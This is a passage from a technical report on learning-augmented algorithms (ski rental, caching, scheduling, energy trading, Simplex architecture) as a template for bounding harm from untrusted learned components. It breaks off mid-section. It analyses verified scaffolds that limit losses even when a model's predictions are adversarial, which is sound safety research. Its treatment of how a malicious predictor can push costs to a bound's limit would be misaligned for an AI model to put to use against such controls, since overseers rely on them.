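# Learning-augmented algorithms as a template for bounding harm from learned components

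## Learned components inside ordinary programs: background

A learning-augmented algorithm is a program that uses a machine-learned model to make better decisions and has a mathematically proven limit on its losses when the model is wrong. The proof covers the ordinary code around the model and requires no assumptions about the model itself, which could be a neural network, a weather forecast or a random number generator. Most of the research concerns routine tasks such as caching, scheduling and database lookups. This research is relevant to AI safety because nobody can prove much about what a large trained model will do, and these guarantees hold without any such proof.

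In this report, the *learned component* is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from training and has no proven properties. The *verified scaffold* is the ordinary program around it, whose relevant properties have been proved. A *prediction* is anything the learned component passes to the scaffold, such as a number, a ranking, a proposed action or a text.

### An idle processor

An idle processor can stay awake, which uses power, or go to sleep, which saves power but takes extra energy when it wakes. The program in charge has to choose without knowing how long the idle period will last. Sleeping wastes energy if work arrives a moment later, though much less than staying awake through an hour-long idle period would. *Learning-Augmented Dynamic Power Management with Multiple States via New Ski Rental Bounds* (Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem. It notes that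 energy makes up as much as 70% of a modern data centre's operating costs, and that idle periods often follow regular patterns, so a model can often forecast their lengths quite well.

Suppose a device uses one unit of energy per millisecond while awake and none while asleep, and waking it takes 100 units. The obvious way to use a forecast of how long an idle period will last is to sleep at once if the forecast is 100 milliseconds or more, and otherwise to stay awake until work arrives. Now suppose the model forecasts 999 of 1,000 idle periods correctly, but forecasts 20 milliseconds for the last one, which lasts an hour. The device uses at most 100 units in each of the first 999 periods and 3.6 million in the last. The total is at least 36 times what it would have used with perfect forecasts, even though the model is right 99.9% of the time, and a longer final period would raise that multiple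 without limit.

### Judging decisions against hindsight

Computer scientists call this an *online problem*. The input arrives piece by piece, and the program must commit to each decision before it sees the next piece. Borodin and Pankratov's draft textbook *Online Algorithms* (2019) explains that "online" refers to the irrevocable decisions and has nothing to do with the internet. A receptionist sending walk-in patients to doctors faces an online problem too.

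No rule for such a problem can be right every time, so the usual yardstick is the best solution in hindsight: the cheapest course of action for someone who knew the whole input in advance. Write OPT(σ) for the cost of that solution on an input sequence σ. An algorithm A has *competitive ratio* c if, for every σ,

cost of A on σ ≤ c · OPT(σ).

The claim covers every input sequence, so one bad sequence refutes it, however rare. Proofs in this area often imagine an adversary who knows the algorithm and picks the input that hurts it most. The algorithm lacks information, not computing power, so the impossibility results do not depend on unproved conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

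*Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules* (Sleator and Tarjan, 1985), the paper that started the field, shows why measuring average performance is not enough. It considers a program that keeps items in an unsorted list, scans from the front to find one, and may rearrange the list after each lookup. The move-to-front rule moves the item just found to the front, while the transpose rule swaps it with the item one place ahead. Earlier work had proved that transpose is at least as good in the long run if lookups are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In practice transpose does much worse, because real lookups come in clusters and so violate the independence assumption. For example, if a program alternates between the last two items, transpose keeps swapping them at the far end, and every lookup scans the whole list. Sleator and Tarjan proved that on any sequence, move-to-front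 takes at most about twice as many steps as the best possible rule, even one that knows the sequence in advance.

### Renting or buying skis

The standard small example is *ski rental*. A skier will ski for an unknown number of days. Renting costs 1 a day, and buying costs B, after which skiing is free. Each morning the slopes are open, the skier must rent or buy. In hindsight, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of B and the number of days skied.

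The simple rule of renting for B − 1 days and buying on day B does nearly as well as any. If the season ends before day B, the skier has only rented, which was optimal. If it lasts at least B days, the skier pays B − 1 in rent and B for the skis. The total is 2B − 1, which is 2 − 1/B times the best possible cost of B. If skis cost 100, the skier pays at most 199, compared with 100 for buying them on the first day.

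No deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 − 1/B. Such a rule either never buys, in which case the ratio has no bound, or fixes in advance the day i on which the skier will buy if the season is still going. If the season ends on that day, the skier has paid (i − 1) + B. When i is at most B, the best possible cost was i, so the ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/i, which is smallest at i = B, where it equals 2 − 1/B. When i is larger than B, the best possible cost was B and the skier has paid at least 2B, so the ratio is at least 2. Choosing the buying day at random, with more weight on later days, can lower the ratio. If the season's length does not depend on the draw, the ratio of expected cost to best possible cost approaches e/(e − 1), about 1.58, as B grows.

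The idle processor poses the same problem. Keeping it awake for a millisecond corresponds to renting for a day, and waking it from sleep corresponds to buying. If the processor goes to sleep at the start of the hundredth idle millisecond, it uses at most 199 units of energy per idle period, however long the period lasts.

The drawback of this protection is that a skier who is obviously staying all winter still rents for B − 1 days before buying. For some problems, the worst-case ratio is also a poor guide to practical performance. In caching, a small fast memory holds k pages, and each request for a page outside it forces the program to fetch that page and evict another. Borodin and Pankratov show that no deterministic eviction rule has a ratio better than k. Evicting the page that has been in the cache longest and evicting the page that has gone unused longest both achieve roughly that ratio,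 although the second rule is far better in practice. Both ratios also get worse as the cache grows, even though larger caches help in practice.

So there is an incentive to use a forecast. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, start with the naive method of buying on the first day if the forecast is at least B days and otherwise renting for the whole season. With a perfect forecast, this costs exactly the optimum. But if skis cost 100 times the daily rent, the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 1,000, it costs ten times the optimum, and that ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer. The aim is to get most of the benefit of good forecasts (*consistency*, the ratio of cost to optimum when predictions are perfect) while capping the ratio for bad ones (*robustness*, the ratio whatever the predictions are).

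### Why accuracy on test data is not a guarantee

*Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, 2018) gives two reasons to doubt that a good enough test score makes a cap unnecessary. First, training usually minimises expected error, so it can improve accuracy on most inputs while allowing larger errors on a few outliers. Second, the statistical theory that justifies applying a test score to new inputs requires those inputs to come from the same distribution as the test set, but conditions drift, and sometimes an opponent picks the inputs. In an everyday example from the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a database planner relies on a learned estimate of how many records a query will match. A reorganisation of the tables makes the estimate obsolete, and the planner picks a slow plan.

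Collecting more test data gives a sharper estimate of an average. It never turns that average into a statement about every input.

A further problem arises when decisions have lasting effects, as a construction by Lykouris and Vassilvitskii shows. With perfect knowledge of the future, the best way to run a cache is to evict the item whose next request is furthest away. Suppose a program with a two-slot cache follows this rule using forecasts. The requests run in cycles of, say, 101, with item a requested once and then b and c alternating for the other 100. The predictor is exactly right on 99 of the 101 requests. It makes a small error on one b, and after each request for a it forecasts that a will return in two steps, when it actually returns in 101. The average error is one position per request, which would look excellent in a test report.

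The program, however, now keeps a in the cache for the whole cycle, because a always seems to be due soon. That leaves one slot for b and c, which evict each other a hundred times. With perfect foresight, the program would need only two fetches per cycle, so it does 50 times worse, and the ratio grows without limit as cycles get longer. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii show that the obvious fix, evicting any item whose forecast return time has passed, also fails. With three slots and forecasts that are consistently two steps early, the program evicts exactly the items it is about to need.

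### Correctness, cost and safety

A scaffold's "guarantee" can mean that the answer is correct, that the cost stays within a known multiple of the optimum, or that the system never enters a forbidden state. Conflating these meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a position paper by Sha, a computer scientist who works on control systems, gives a clear example of a *correctness guarantee*. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they can. They let the fast program work on the list only through a verified interface that can reorder items but cannot add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a verified check goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, bubble sort sorts the list. The output is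 therefore correct whatever component is used in place of the fast program, and Sha points out that even a human could do the sorting. The design works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. The check still adds time to every run, and the time spent on the fast program is wasted whenever it fails.

Ski rental offers nothing comparable to check, because whether renting is right on the fifth day of the season depends on how many days of skiing are still to come. A *cost guarantee* therefore limits how much any prediction can make the scaffold spend. It requires an agreed numerical cost and an optimum to compare with, and it permits every outcome whose cost is within the bound. A bound of twice the optimum may be acceptable for skis or electricity, but it is much less reassuring if the cost includes something irreversible.

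A *safety guarantee* concerns states that must never occur. Sha's example is a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, and the drug can kill, so the pump as a whole has to be safe whatever the patient does. In such systems, the scaffold may be unable to tell whether a command is correct, but it can still check whether the resulting state would lie within the region from which a simpler, trusted controller can keep things stable. If it might not, the scaffold rejects the command. Otherwise it lets the command through, even though the command may not be a good one. This requires a model of what commands do and a trusted controller to hand over to.

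Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, an early report on this approach, separates safety from performance. It divides a plant's states into operational states, mishap states (those involving damage or injury), and hazardous states, which are neither. Safety specifications exclude the mishap states, so a plant that never starts up would satisfy them. Response time and accuracy belong to separate performance specifications.

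The guarantees also cover different properties. A database index can return the right record every time and still be too slow to use, while a heating schedule can minimize its cost function and still let the pipes freeze if that function ignores them. Each guarantee holds for any *output* of the learned component, provided the component cannot affect the system in any other way. This condition is easy to forget, and Sha includes it among the things engineers must verify: faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the scaffold or the simple part, and the simple part must be able to run in time. The unverified sorting program therefore runs in its own virtual machine.

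### Origins

The earliest work concerned safety and came from control engineering, where the original worry was software upgrades. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi describe a factory where researchers had found a better process and tested it in a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had stopped production. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem. The improvement has no effect if engineers upgrade only a minority of the copies, and once they upgrade a majority, the vote no longer protects against a bug in the new version. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi instead propose the Simplex architecture, which runs the new controller and keeps a reliable one ready to take over. Sha developed the principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral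 dissertation supervised by Sha, interprets it as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha's main example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. The sophisticated controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

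The algorithmic work began separately, about two decades later. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) proposed replacing database indexes with trained models that predict where a record is. They conceded that machine learning lacks the guarantees people expect of an index, and restored correctness by searching sorted data around the predicted position. They proved no bound on performance in terms of the model's error. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii proved a bound of this kind for caching in 2018. Their algorithm's competitive ratio improves as predictions improve and never exceeds a constant multiple of log k, where k is the cache size. Without predictions, no randomised algorithm can improve on log k by more than a constant factor. Kumar and colleagues presented results on ski rental and job scheduling at NeurIPS the same year. They credit a slightly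 earlier paper by Medina and Vassilvitskii, on setting reserve prices in auctions, with starting the study of online algorithms that use learned predictions.

According to Zhao and colleagues, researchers worked until about 2022 on improving the trade-offs for a handful of classical problems, and have since moved on to predictions in the form of probability distributions, to several predictors at once, and to limits on how often a program may query a predictor. Language models are a recent addition to the possible predictors, but Zhao and colleagues warn that using one does not guarantee consistency or robustness without a new mathematical model and a new proof.

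## Consistency and robustness, and the trade-off between them

When skis cost 100 times a day's rental, a skier who ignores the forecast pays up to 1.99 times the optimum, while one who follows it blindly can pay any multiple of the optimum. Researchers describe the algorithms between these extremes by two ratios of cost to the optimum. Consistency is the worst ratio when the prediction is right, and robustness is the worst ratio whatever the prediction.

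### Definitions

Let A(σ, y) be the cost of algorithm A on input σ when the learned component predicts y. As before, OPT(σ) is the best possible cost in hindsight.

- A is *c-consistent* if A(σ, y) ≤ c · OPT(σ) for every σ and every y that is correct for σ.
- A is *r-robust* if A(σ, y) ≤ r · OPT(σ) for every σ and every y.

If the algorithm makes random choices, A(σ, y) stands for its expected cost.

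Consistency and robustness are both worst-case measures, and they differ only in the range of predictions they cover. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) stresses that even consistency is a worst case, taken over all correct predictions. It does not measure average performance when predictions are correct.

Robustness matters for safety because its bound must hold for every y, with no probabilities and no assumption about how the learned component makes its mistakes. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) makes this explicit by letting a malicious party write the prediction. This adversary picks the input and the prediction together, and may read the algorithm's code first. A robustness proof therefore covers a stale model, a broken sensor and a model trained to make the algorithm perform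 as badly as possible, and the scaffold never has to work out which one it has. However, y must be a prediction of the expected type. If the scaffold expects a number of days and receives a paragraph of text, or nothing, the theorem applies only after the scaffold has replaced that output with a number.

An algorithm that ignores its predictions has equal consistency and robustness, both 1.99 in the ski example. *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) describes the ideal as robustness no worse than that of a standard algorithm without predictions. Many algorithms fall short of this ideal, and the usual definition of robustness does not require it. Zhao and colleagues point out that a robust algorithm may do worse in the worst case than the best prediction-free algorithm, in exchange for better consistency. Switching off the model can therefore improve the worst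 case of a system described as robust.

Because each algorithm has two numbers, many pairs of algorithms have no clear winner. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of one with ratios 2 and 10 and another with ratios 4 and 8. One can instead look for *Pareto-optimal* algorithms, those for which no other algorithm is better on one number and at least as good on the other.

### The ski-rental rule with predictions

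The naive rule of obeying the forecast outright can go wrong both ways: a wrong short forecast leads to unlimited rent, and a wrong long one can make the skier pay B for a single day. Kumar and colleagues repair both branches by moving the day of purchase. They use a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust:

- if the forecast is at least B days, buy at the start of day λB;
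- if the forecast is below B days, buy at the start of day B/λ.

Both days are rounded up to whole numbers.

To see where these days come from, recall that the worst season for a skier who plans to buy on day M is one that ends on that very day, at a total cost of M − 1 + B. The worst ratio is therefore

(M − 1 + B)/M when M ≤ B, and (M − 1 + B)/B when M > B.

If this ratio is capped at 1 + 1/λ, then, apart from rounding, the formula on the left allows any M of at least λB, and the formula on the right allows any M up to B/λ. The skier can therefore buy on any day from λB to B/λ and use the forecast to choose the day. The rule does this, choosing the earliest permitted day when the forecast is long and the latest when it is short, so its robustness is 1 + 1/λ.

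The rule is (1 + λ)-consistent. If a forecast of a long season is correct, the skier pays at most λB in rent and B for the skis, and the optimum is B, so the ratio is at most 1 + λ. If a forecast of a short season is correct, the season ends before day B, so the skier rents throughout, which is optimal.

With B = 100 and λ = 1/2, the consistency bound is 1.5 and the robustness bound is 3. If the forecast is 300 days, the skier buys on day 50 after paying 49 in rent, for a total of 149. If the season lasts 300 days, the optimum is 100 and the ratio is 1.49. If it ends on day 50, the optimum is 50 and the ratio is 2.98. If the forecast is instead 30 days, the skier plans to buy on day 200. If that forecast is right, the skier pays 30, which is optimal. If the season lasts 300 days, the skier pays 199 in rent and 100 for the skis, or 2.99 times the optimum.

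The largest forecast error does not cause the largest loss. If the forecast is 300 days and the season lasts 10, the skier is still renting when the season ends and has lost nothing.

Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii suggest a small λ for someone confident in the predictions and a larger one for someone averse to risk. If a forecast of a long season is right, the rule with λ = 1/2 costs 149, while the prediction-free rule costs 199. In the worst case where the forecast is wrong, the rule still costs 149, but the prediction-free rule costs only 50. The rule therefore saves 50 when the forecast is right and loses 99 in the worst case. If every wrong forecast were of the worst kind, forecasts of a long season would have to be right about two thirds of the time for the rule to save money on average. The skier has to choose λ before the season, when the forecast's error is still unknown.

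Choosing at random at the start whether to follow the prediction blindly or ignore it does not by itself bound the worst case. Zhao and colleagues note that if blind following has an unbounded worst case, so does every such mixture. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unlimited loss makes the expected loss unlimited, so the cap has to apply inside the branch that follows the prediction.

### Why the trade-off is unavoidable

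No deterministic rule with consistency 1 + λ can have much better robustness than the one above, and the proof takes only a few lines. This version comes from *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020), where Wei and Zhang note that the result had appeared in two earlier papers.

Given a forecast of more than (1 + λ)B days, any deterministic rule with consistency 1 + λ, where λ is below 1, fixes a day t on which the skier will buy if the season is still going. If the forecast is correct, the optimum is B, so the skier may spend at most (1 + λ)B.

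1. The skier cannot rent for the whole season, because the rent alone would exceed (1 + λ)B.
2. The skier cannot buy after day B, because the total would be at least 2B.
3. So t is at most B, and the total of t − 1 + B must be at most (1 + λ)B. This gives t ≤ λB + 1.

If the forecast stays the same but the season ends on day t, the skier still buys that day, because everything up to then has looked the same as in a long season. The skier's cost is t − 1 + B and the optimal cost is t, so the ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/t. This ratio is at least 1 + (B − 1)/(λB + 1), which approaches 1 + 1/λ as B grows.

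The argument needs only two futures that look identical until the skier buys skis. Most lower-bound proofs in this area have the same structure.

Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the exact trade-off for finite prices. If a rule's consistency is 1 + (k − 1)/B for some whole number k from 1 to B, its robustness is at least 1 + (B − 1)/k. With B = 100 and k = 50, consistency is 1.49 and robustness is at least 2.98. With k = 1, consistency is perfect, but robustness is at least 100. The theorem holds for advice of any length, and a single bit indicating whether the season will last at least B days is enough to reach the bound. Unless there is already a reason to trust it, a learned component that supplied a full weather history and a day-by-day forecast would not improve the trade-off, because a malicious component could send the same long message before a short season.

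The theorem concerns the worst forecast, though, and not every forecast carries this price. After a short one, the skier can simply plan to buy on day B. If the forecast is right, the skier never gets that far and pays the optimum. If it is wrong, the ratio is at most 2 − 1/B, the same as without predictions. Li and colleagues conclude that waiting until day B/λ is unnecessary if only these two numbers matter. (The wait does have a use when the forecast is slightly off. With a forecast of 99 days and a season of 100, a skier who buys on day 100 pays 199, while one who is still waiting for day 200 pays 100.)

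The trade-off also varies among long forecasts. Suppose skis cost 100 and the forecast is 105 days. With λ = 1/2, the skier would buy on day 50, for a ratio of 1.49 if the forecast is right and 2.98 in the worst case. The skier could instead rent for all 105 days and buy on day 106 if the season is still going. This lowers both ratios, to 1.05 (105 against 100) if the forecast is right and 2.05 (205 against 100) in the worst case. The proof still holds because it used a forecast longer than (1 + λ)B, which is 150 days here. Li and colleagues call an algorithm *strongly optimal* if it is Pareto-optimal both overall and for each individual prediction, and they show that the rule from Kumar and colleagues has only the overall property.

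### Choosing the day at random

Randomization improves the trade-off without removing it. In the randomized rule from Kumar and colleagues, the skier draws a buying day at random. If the forecast is long, the skier draws from the first λB days, with somewhat more weight on later ones. If it is short, the skier draws from the first B/λ days.

With B = 100, λ = 1/2 and a long forecast, the algorithm draws the buying day from days 1 to 50. The weights make the expected cost 2.53 times the optimum whichever of those 50 days is the last of the season, so an adversary gains nothing by picking one day over another. If the season is long, the expected cost is about 127, or 1.27 times the optimum. For large B, consistency is λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) and robustness is 1/(1 − e^(−λ)).

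| λ | Deterministic: consistency | Deterministic: robustness | Randomized: consistency | Randomized: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.27 | 2.54 |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 5 | 1.13 | 4.52 |
| 1/10 | 1.1 | 11 | 1.05 | 10.51 |

A fairer comparison holds robustness fixed. Polak's lecture slides, *Algorithms with Predictions* (2026), give the consistency of each rule as a function of its robustness w. It is w/(w − 1) for the deterministic rule and w · ln(w/(w − 1)) for the randomized one. At a robustness of 3, the deterministic rule has a consistency of 1.5 and the randomized rule has a consistency of 1.22.

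Wei and Zhang proved that no randomized rule does better. They described a rule by its probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, … of buying on each day, given a fixed forecast. Expected cost is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so the consistency requirement is one linear inequality, for the season that matches the forecast, and the robustness requirement is one linear inequality for each possible length of season. A rule with a given pair of ratios therefore exists exactly when a linear program has a solution. The program has infinitely many constraints, but for a long enough forecast they reduced it to a finite one and solved it by hand. They found that a robustness of γ requires a consistency of at least γ · ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)), which is the curve in the table.

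These numbers are expectations, and a single skier can do far worse. In the example with B = 100, the chance of buying on day 1 is about 1.5%, and if the season ends that day, the skier has paid 100 times the optimum. For a company with thousands of idle processors, the average matters most. For a decision that comes up once, an expected ratio of 2.54 is much weaker protection than a deterministic ratio of 3. The expected bound also assumes that the adversary fixes the season's length without knowing the random draw, so the scaffold has to generate the random numbers where the learned component can neither see nor influence them.

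In the conference version of their paper, Kumar and colleagues claimed slightly stronger robustness for the randomized rule than they could prove. The corrected version credits Chenyang Xu with finding the error, but Wei and Zhang quote the uncorrected formula. The difference vanishes as B grows and matters little for ski rental. Still, someone has to check the proof, because the appeal of this approach is that the proof replaces trust in the model.

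### Steeper and gentler trade-offs

Ski rental falls somewhere between problems where an algorithm can use predictions with almost no loss of worst-case protection and problems where even modest consistency requires giving up most of that protection.

The standard example of a small trade-off is looking up an entry in a sorted list of n items. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii describe a search that starts at the predicted position and moves outward, doubling the distance each time, until it has bracketed the target. Ordinary binary search then finds the target within that range. The number of comparisons is about twice the logarithm of the prediction's error. A perfect prediction makes the search almost instant, and since no prediction can be off by more than n places, the worst case takes only about twice as many comparisons as ordinary binary search. The trade-off is also small in caching,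 where Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging*, combine perfect consistency with a robustness within an additive constant of the best ratio possible without predictions.

The trade-off is much worse when selling something at a fluctuating price. In *one-max search*, a seller sees offers one at a time and must accept or reject each immediately, knowing only that prices lie between L and U. Write θ for U/L. Without predictions, the best guarantee is a ratio of √θ, which the seller gets by accepting the first offer of at least √(LU). Li and colleagues cite a lower bound for sellers who have a prediction of the highest offer: a robustness of γ requires a consistency of at least θ/γ. If prices range from 10 to 1,000, the prediction-free ratio is 10. A consistency of 2 then means a robustness of at least 50. Perfect consistency means a robustness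 of at least 100, which is a worthless guarantee because the seller could get it by accepting any offer.

*Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder version of the problem that arises in buying electricity. A factory or data centre must buy one unit of energy over T rounds. In each round it sees the current price, which lies between L and U, and decides how much to buy before seeing the next price. At the end it pays for the energy plus a *peak charge*, which is C times its largest purchase in any single round. It therefore has to weigh buying a lot when the price is low against spreading purchases out to reduce the peak charge. Every possible plan costs at least L + C/T, so the ratio κ = U/(L + C/T) measures how high the price can go relative to the lowest conceivable bill.

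Without predictions, their algorithm has a ratio of at most 2√κ, and no algorithm improves on √κ by more than a constant factor. With predictions, any algorithm with consistency 1 + ε has a robustness of at least κ/(12(1 + ε)). The proof again uses two futures that look alike for a while:

1. In the first half of the rounds the price sits at a moderate level p, and the learned component advises buying the whole unit in equal parts during that half. They choose p so that following the advice costs U/(2(1 + ε)) in total.
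2. In one future, the price then jumps to U. The advice was optimal, so consistency limits the buyer to a total of U/2. Anything left over from the first half costs U per unit, which means the buyer must already have bought at least half the unit.
3. In the other future, the price falls to L. The buyer has made the same purchases as before, at a cost of at least U/(4(1 + ε)). With hindsight, the buyer would have waited and spread the purchases over the cheap rounds, for at most 3(L + C/T).

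Dividing one cost by the other gives the bound.

Suppose κ is 10,000 in the trading problem. An algorithm without predictions has a ratio of at most 200, while one with perfect consistency has a robustness of at least 833. Accepting 10% extra cost under perfect predictions lowers that bound only to 758. In ski rental with B = 100, accepting roughly the same extra cost lowers robustness from 100 to about 11. To bring robustness back to 200 in the trading problem, the buyer would have to accept a consistency above 4, at which point the forecast provides little benefit.

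Averaging does not solve the problem here either. Bibbens and colleagues analyse a buyer who purchases a weighted average of the amounts recommended by the advice and by the prediction-free algorithm. If the advice is to buy everything in one round, the buyer incurs a fixed fraction of that peak, and the robustness guarantee can grow in proportion to T. Their better algorithm follows the advice only while the accumulated cost of doing so stays within a budget, and it limits how much the buyer can purchase in any round. It matches the lower bound up to constant factors. On historical prices from four US grid regions, with day-ahead prices as predictions, their learning-augmented algorithms came within about 20% of the optimum on average, far better than in these worst cases.

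### Irreversible commitments

An obvious explanation for these differences is that the trade-off comes from decisions that cannot be undone. The skier cannot return the skis, the seller cannot recall a rejected offer, and the factory cannot erase a peak. In contrast, a search through a sorted list can recover from a wrong guess after a few wasted comparisons, and a cache can fetch back an evicted page after one miss. Two algorithms by Angelopoulos and colleagues also fit the pattern. Their algorithm for packing items into bins, which cannot move an item once it is placed, has a ratio of 1.5 with trusted advice and 6 with untrusted advice. Their algorithm for keeping a list in a convenient order, which can reverse earlier moves, has ratios of 5/3 and 5/2. But these are guarantees for particular algorithms, and a better bin-packing algorithm might narrow the difference.

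The trade-off also appears in scheduling, a problem that does not resemble ski rental. A processor must run n jobs so as to minimize the sum of their completion times. A job's length becomes known only when the job finishes, but the scheduler can pause any job and resume it later without penalty. Without predictions, sharing the processor equally among the unfinished jobs gives a competitive ratio of 2 − 2/(n + 1), or 1.98 for 100 jobs. Wei and Zhang prove, however, that any perfectly consistent algorithm has a robustness of at least n.

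Suppose the forecast is that each of 100 jobs will take an hour. If that is right, the only optimal schedules run the jobs one after another, so a perfectly consistent scheduler spends the first hour entirely on one job. If the other 99 need only an instant each, all 100 jobs finish after an hour or more, and their completion times add up to about 100 hours. Running the tiny jobs first would have reduced that sum to about one hour. The scheduler could pause jobs without penalty, but to be perfectly consistent it had to finish the first job before starting another.

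So irreversibility of actions cannot be the whole explanation. Counting the lost hour itself as irreversible would make the idea too broad to explain anything, since a cache miss is just as irreversible, yet caching algorithms can be made robust with little loss of consistency.

Ski rental provides a counterexample in the other direction. Buying skis is just as irreversible after a short forecast as after a long one, but after a short forecast, perfect consistency does not worsen the worst-case guarantee. The prediction-free rule already starts by renting, so a skier who follows a forecast of a short season never departs from that rule.

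A better explanation for all these cases is how much the algorithm must commit to a prediction before it has evidence about whether the prediction is right. In the trading problem, consistency requires the buyer to purchase half the energy before the later prices appear. In a sorted list, every comparison tests the prediction and takes little time. Scheduling shows the effect of allowing a few tests. If the scheduler may do 10% worse than the optimum when predictions are perfect, it can run each of the other 99 jobs for about six minutes before finishing the first one, which is enough to complete any that are actually tiny. The lower bound then drops from 100 to about 2.2.

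Nobody has shown that an algorithm can get that low. Kumar and colleagues run two methods side by side, one that works on the job with the shortest forecast and one that shares time equally among the jobs. When the first method gets five sixths of the processor's time, the consistency is 1.1 and the robustness is 12. For two jobs, Wei and Zhang give an algorithm that matches their lower bound. Its robustness is 2 at perfect consistency, compared with 4/3 without predictions. For larger numbers of jobs, Li and colleagues still listed the best trade-off as an open question in 2025.

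Being able to reverse an action matters a great deal because it lets an algorithm test predictions with little loss. If the scheduler could not pause jobs, no algorithm would have a useful worst-case guarantee. Running the jobs in order of their forecast lengths would still be optimal when the forecasts are right, but the scheduler could not recover when they are wrong. However, a scaffold that can undo everything may still lose a lot by following predictions too closely, and one whose actions are final may lose nothing if the prediction agrees with the safe rule. This is an interpretation of a few examples, and no general theorem supports it.

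### What robustness leaves open

A robustness of 3 allows the learned component to raise the cost to three times the optimum every time. A malicious forecaster who understands the rule can make the skier pay 2.98 times the optimum season after season. The theorem does not require the scaffold to detect this, and λ stays fixed.

The bound is also a multiple of the best cost in hindsight. Zhao and colleagues note that the definitions assume this optimum is positive and that problems with a zero optimum need an additive allowance. This is a technicality when the cost is rent or electricity, but when the cost is harm, the optimum is normally zero, because the best course of action in hindsight usually harms nobody. Any multiple of zero is zero, so a purely multiplicative bound would then forbid all harm, and in general no algorithm that has to act under uncertainty can meet it. An additive allowance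 makes the requirement feasible, but somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable, because the theory doesn't specify an amount.

An allowance or a ratio can be stated only if the outcomes being compared are measured in the same unit. The skier can compare renting with buying because both have a price, and the whole analysis depends on the number B. The same reasoning could limit how much a cloud-purchasing agent overspends on servers. It can't bound the harm from a leaked customer database unless someone first assigns a price to the leak, and the guarantee is then only as meaningful as that price.

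Finally, the losses must be bounded. In ski rental, the skier can limit them at any moment by paying B to stop renting for good. In the trading problem, the bound comes from the assumption that prices never exceed a known U. Bibbens and colleagues point out that without known bounds on prices, the ratio of any online algorithm can be arbitrarily large, even with no peak charge. Even when the price range is known, if the buyer does not know how many rounds remain and prices can fall to zero, every algorithm's ratio grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds. A buyer who commits early may see prices keep falling, and one who waits may find that the next round is the last and the price is U. These failures occur even without a learned component, and adding one cannot create a worst-case guarantee that the problem itself rules out.

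## Prediction error and what happens between perfect and useless predictions

Most real forecasts are imperfect but not adversarial, such as a forecast of 110 days for a season that lasts 104. Consistency applies only to perfect forecasts, which leaves the robustness bound, and that bound is the same even for a forecast chosen by an adversary. A better bound for forecasts that are nearly right requires a measure of prediction error.

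### Error and smoothness

In ski rental, the *prediction error* η is usually the difference in days between the forecast and the season's actual length. *Smoothness* is a bound on cost that grows with the error. For some non-decreasing function f,

A(σ, y) ≤ f(η) · OPT(σ) for every σ and every y.

Kumar and colleagues proved that under their deterministic rule, the ratio of cost to optimum is at most the smaller of

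1 + 1/λ and 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ)OPT).

The expression on the left is the robustness bound, and the one on the right starts at the consistency bound and rises with the error. With B = 100, λ = 1/2, a forecast of 110 days and a season of 90, the error is 20 and the bound is 1.94. The skier buys on day 50 and pays 149, while the optimum is 90, so the ratio is 1.66.

The factor 1/(1 − λ) comes from the case where the forecast is below B days but the season lasts at least B/λ days, so the skier rents until day B/λ and then buys. The error η then exceeds B/λ − B, which equals (1 − λ)B/λ. The rent is less than B/λ and therefore less than η/(1 − λ), so it can be large only if the error is large.

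With λ = 1/2, the two expressions are equal when the error is three quarters of the optimum. For larger errors, the ceiling of 3 is the lower bound on the ratio's worst case, and it is what limits the loss. Kumar and colleagues also show that the naive rule, which always follows the forecast, never costs more than OPT + η. For small errors, this bound is lower. If the optimum is 100 and the forecast is 5 days off, it guarantees a ratio of at most 1.05, compared with 1.6 for λ = 1/2. But if the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 1,000, the error is 901 and the bound is 1,001, so the theorem, though correct, gives no protection against the tenfold loss described earlier.

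Zhao and colleagues point out that a smoothness bound implies robustness only if f never exceeds some constant. For a sorted list, f is bounded because no position can be off by more than the list's length. Where errors have no limit, anyone relying on smoothness alone has to assume that the learned component's error will stay small.

### Brittleness

The ski-rental rule's performance worsens gradually as prediction error grows, up to a fixed limit. Some algorithms with the best possible combination of consistency and robustness do not degrade gradually. *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) shows this for *one-way trading*. A trader has to convert a fixed budget into another currency while the exchange rate moves between 1 and a known maximum M. At each new rate, the trader decides how much to convert and cannot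 reverse the decision. The trader converts whatever remains at the end at the last rate. The best plan in hindsight is to convert everything at the highest rate.

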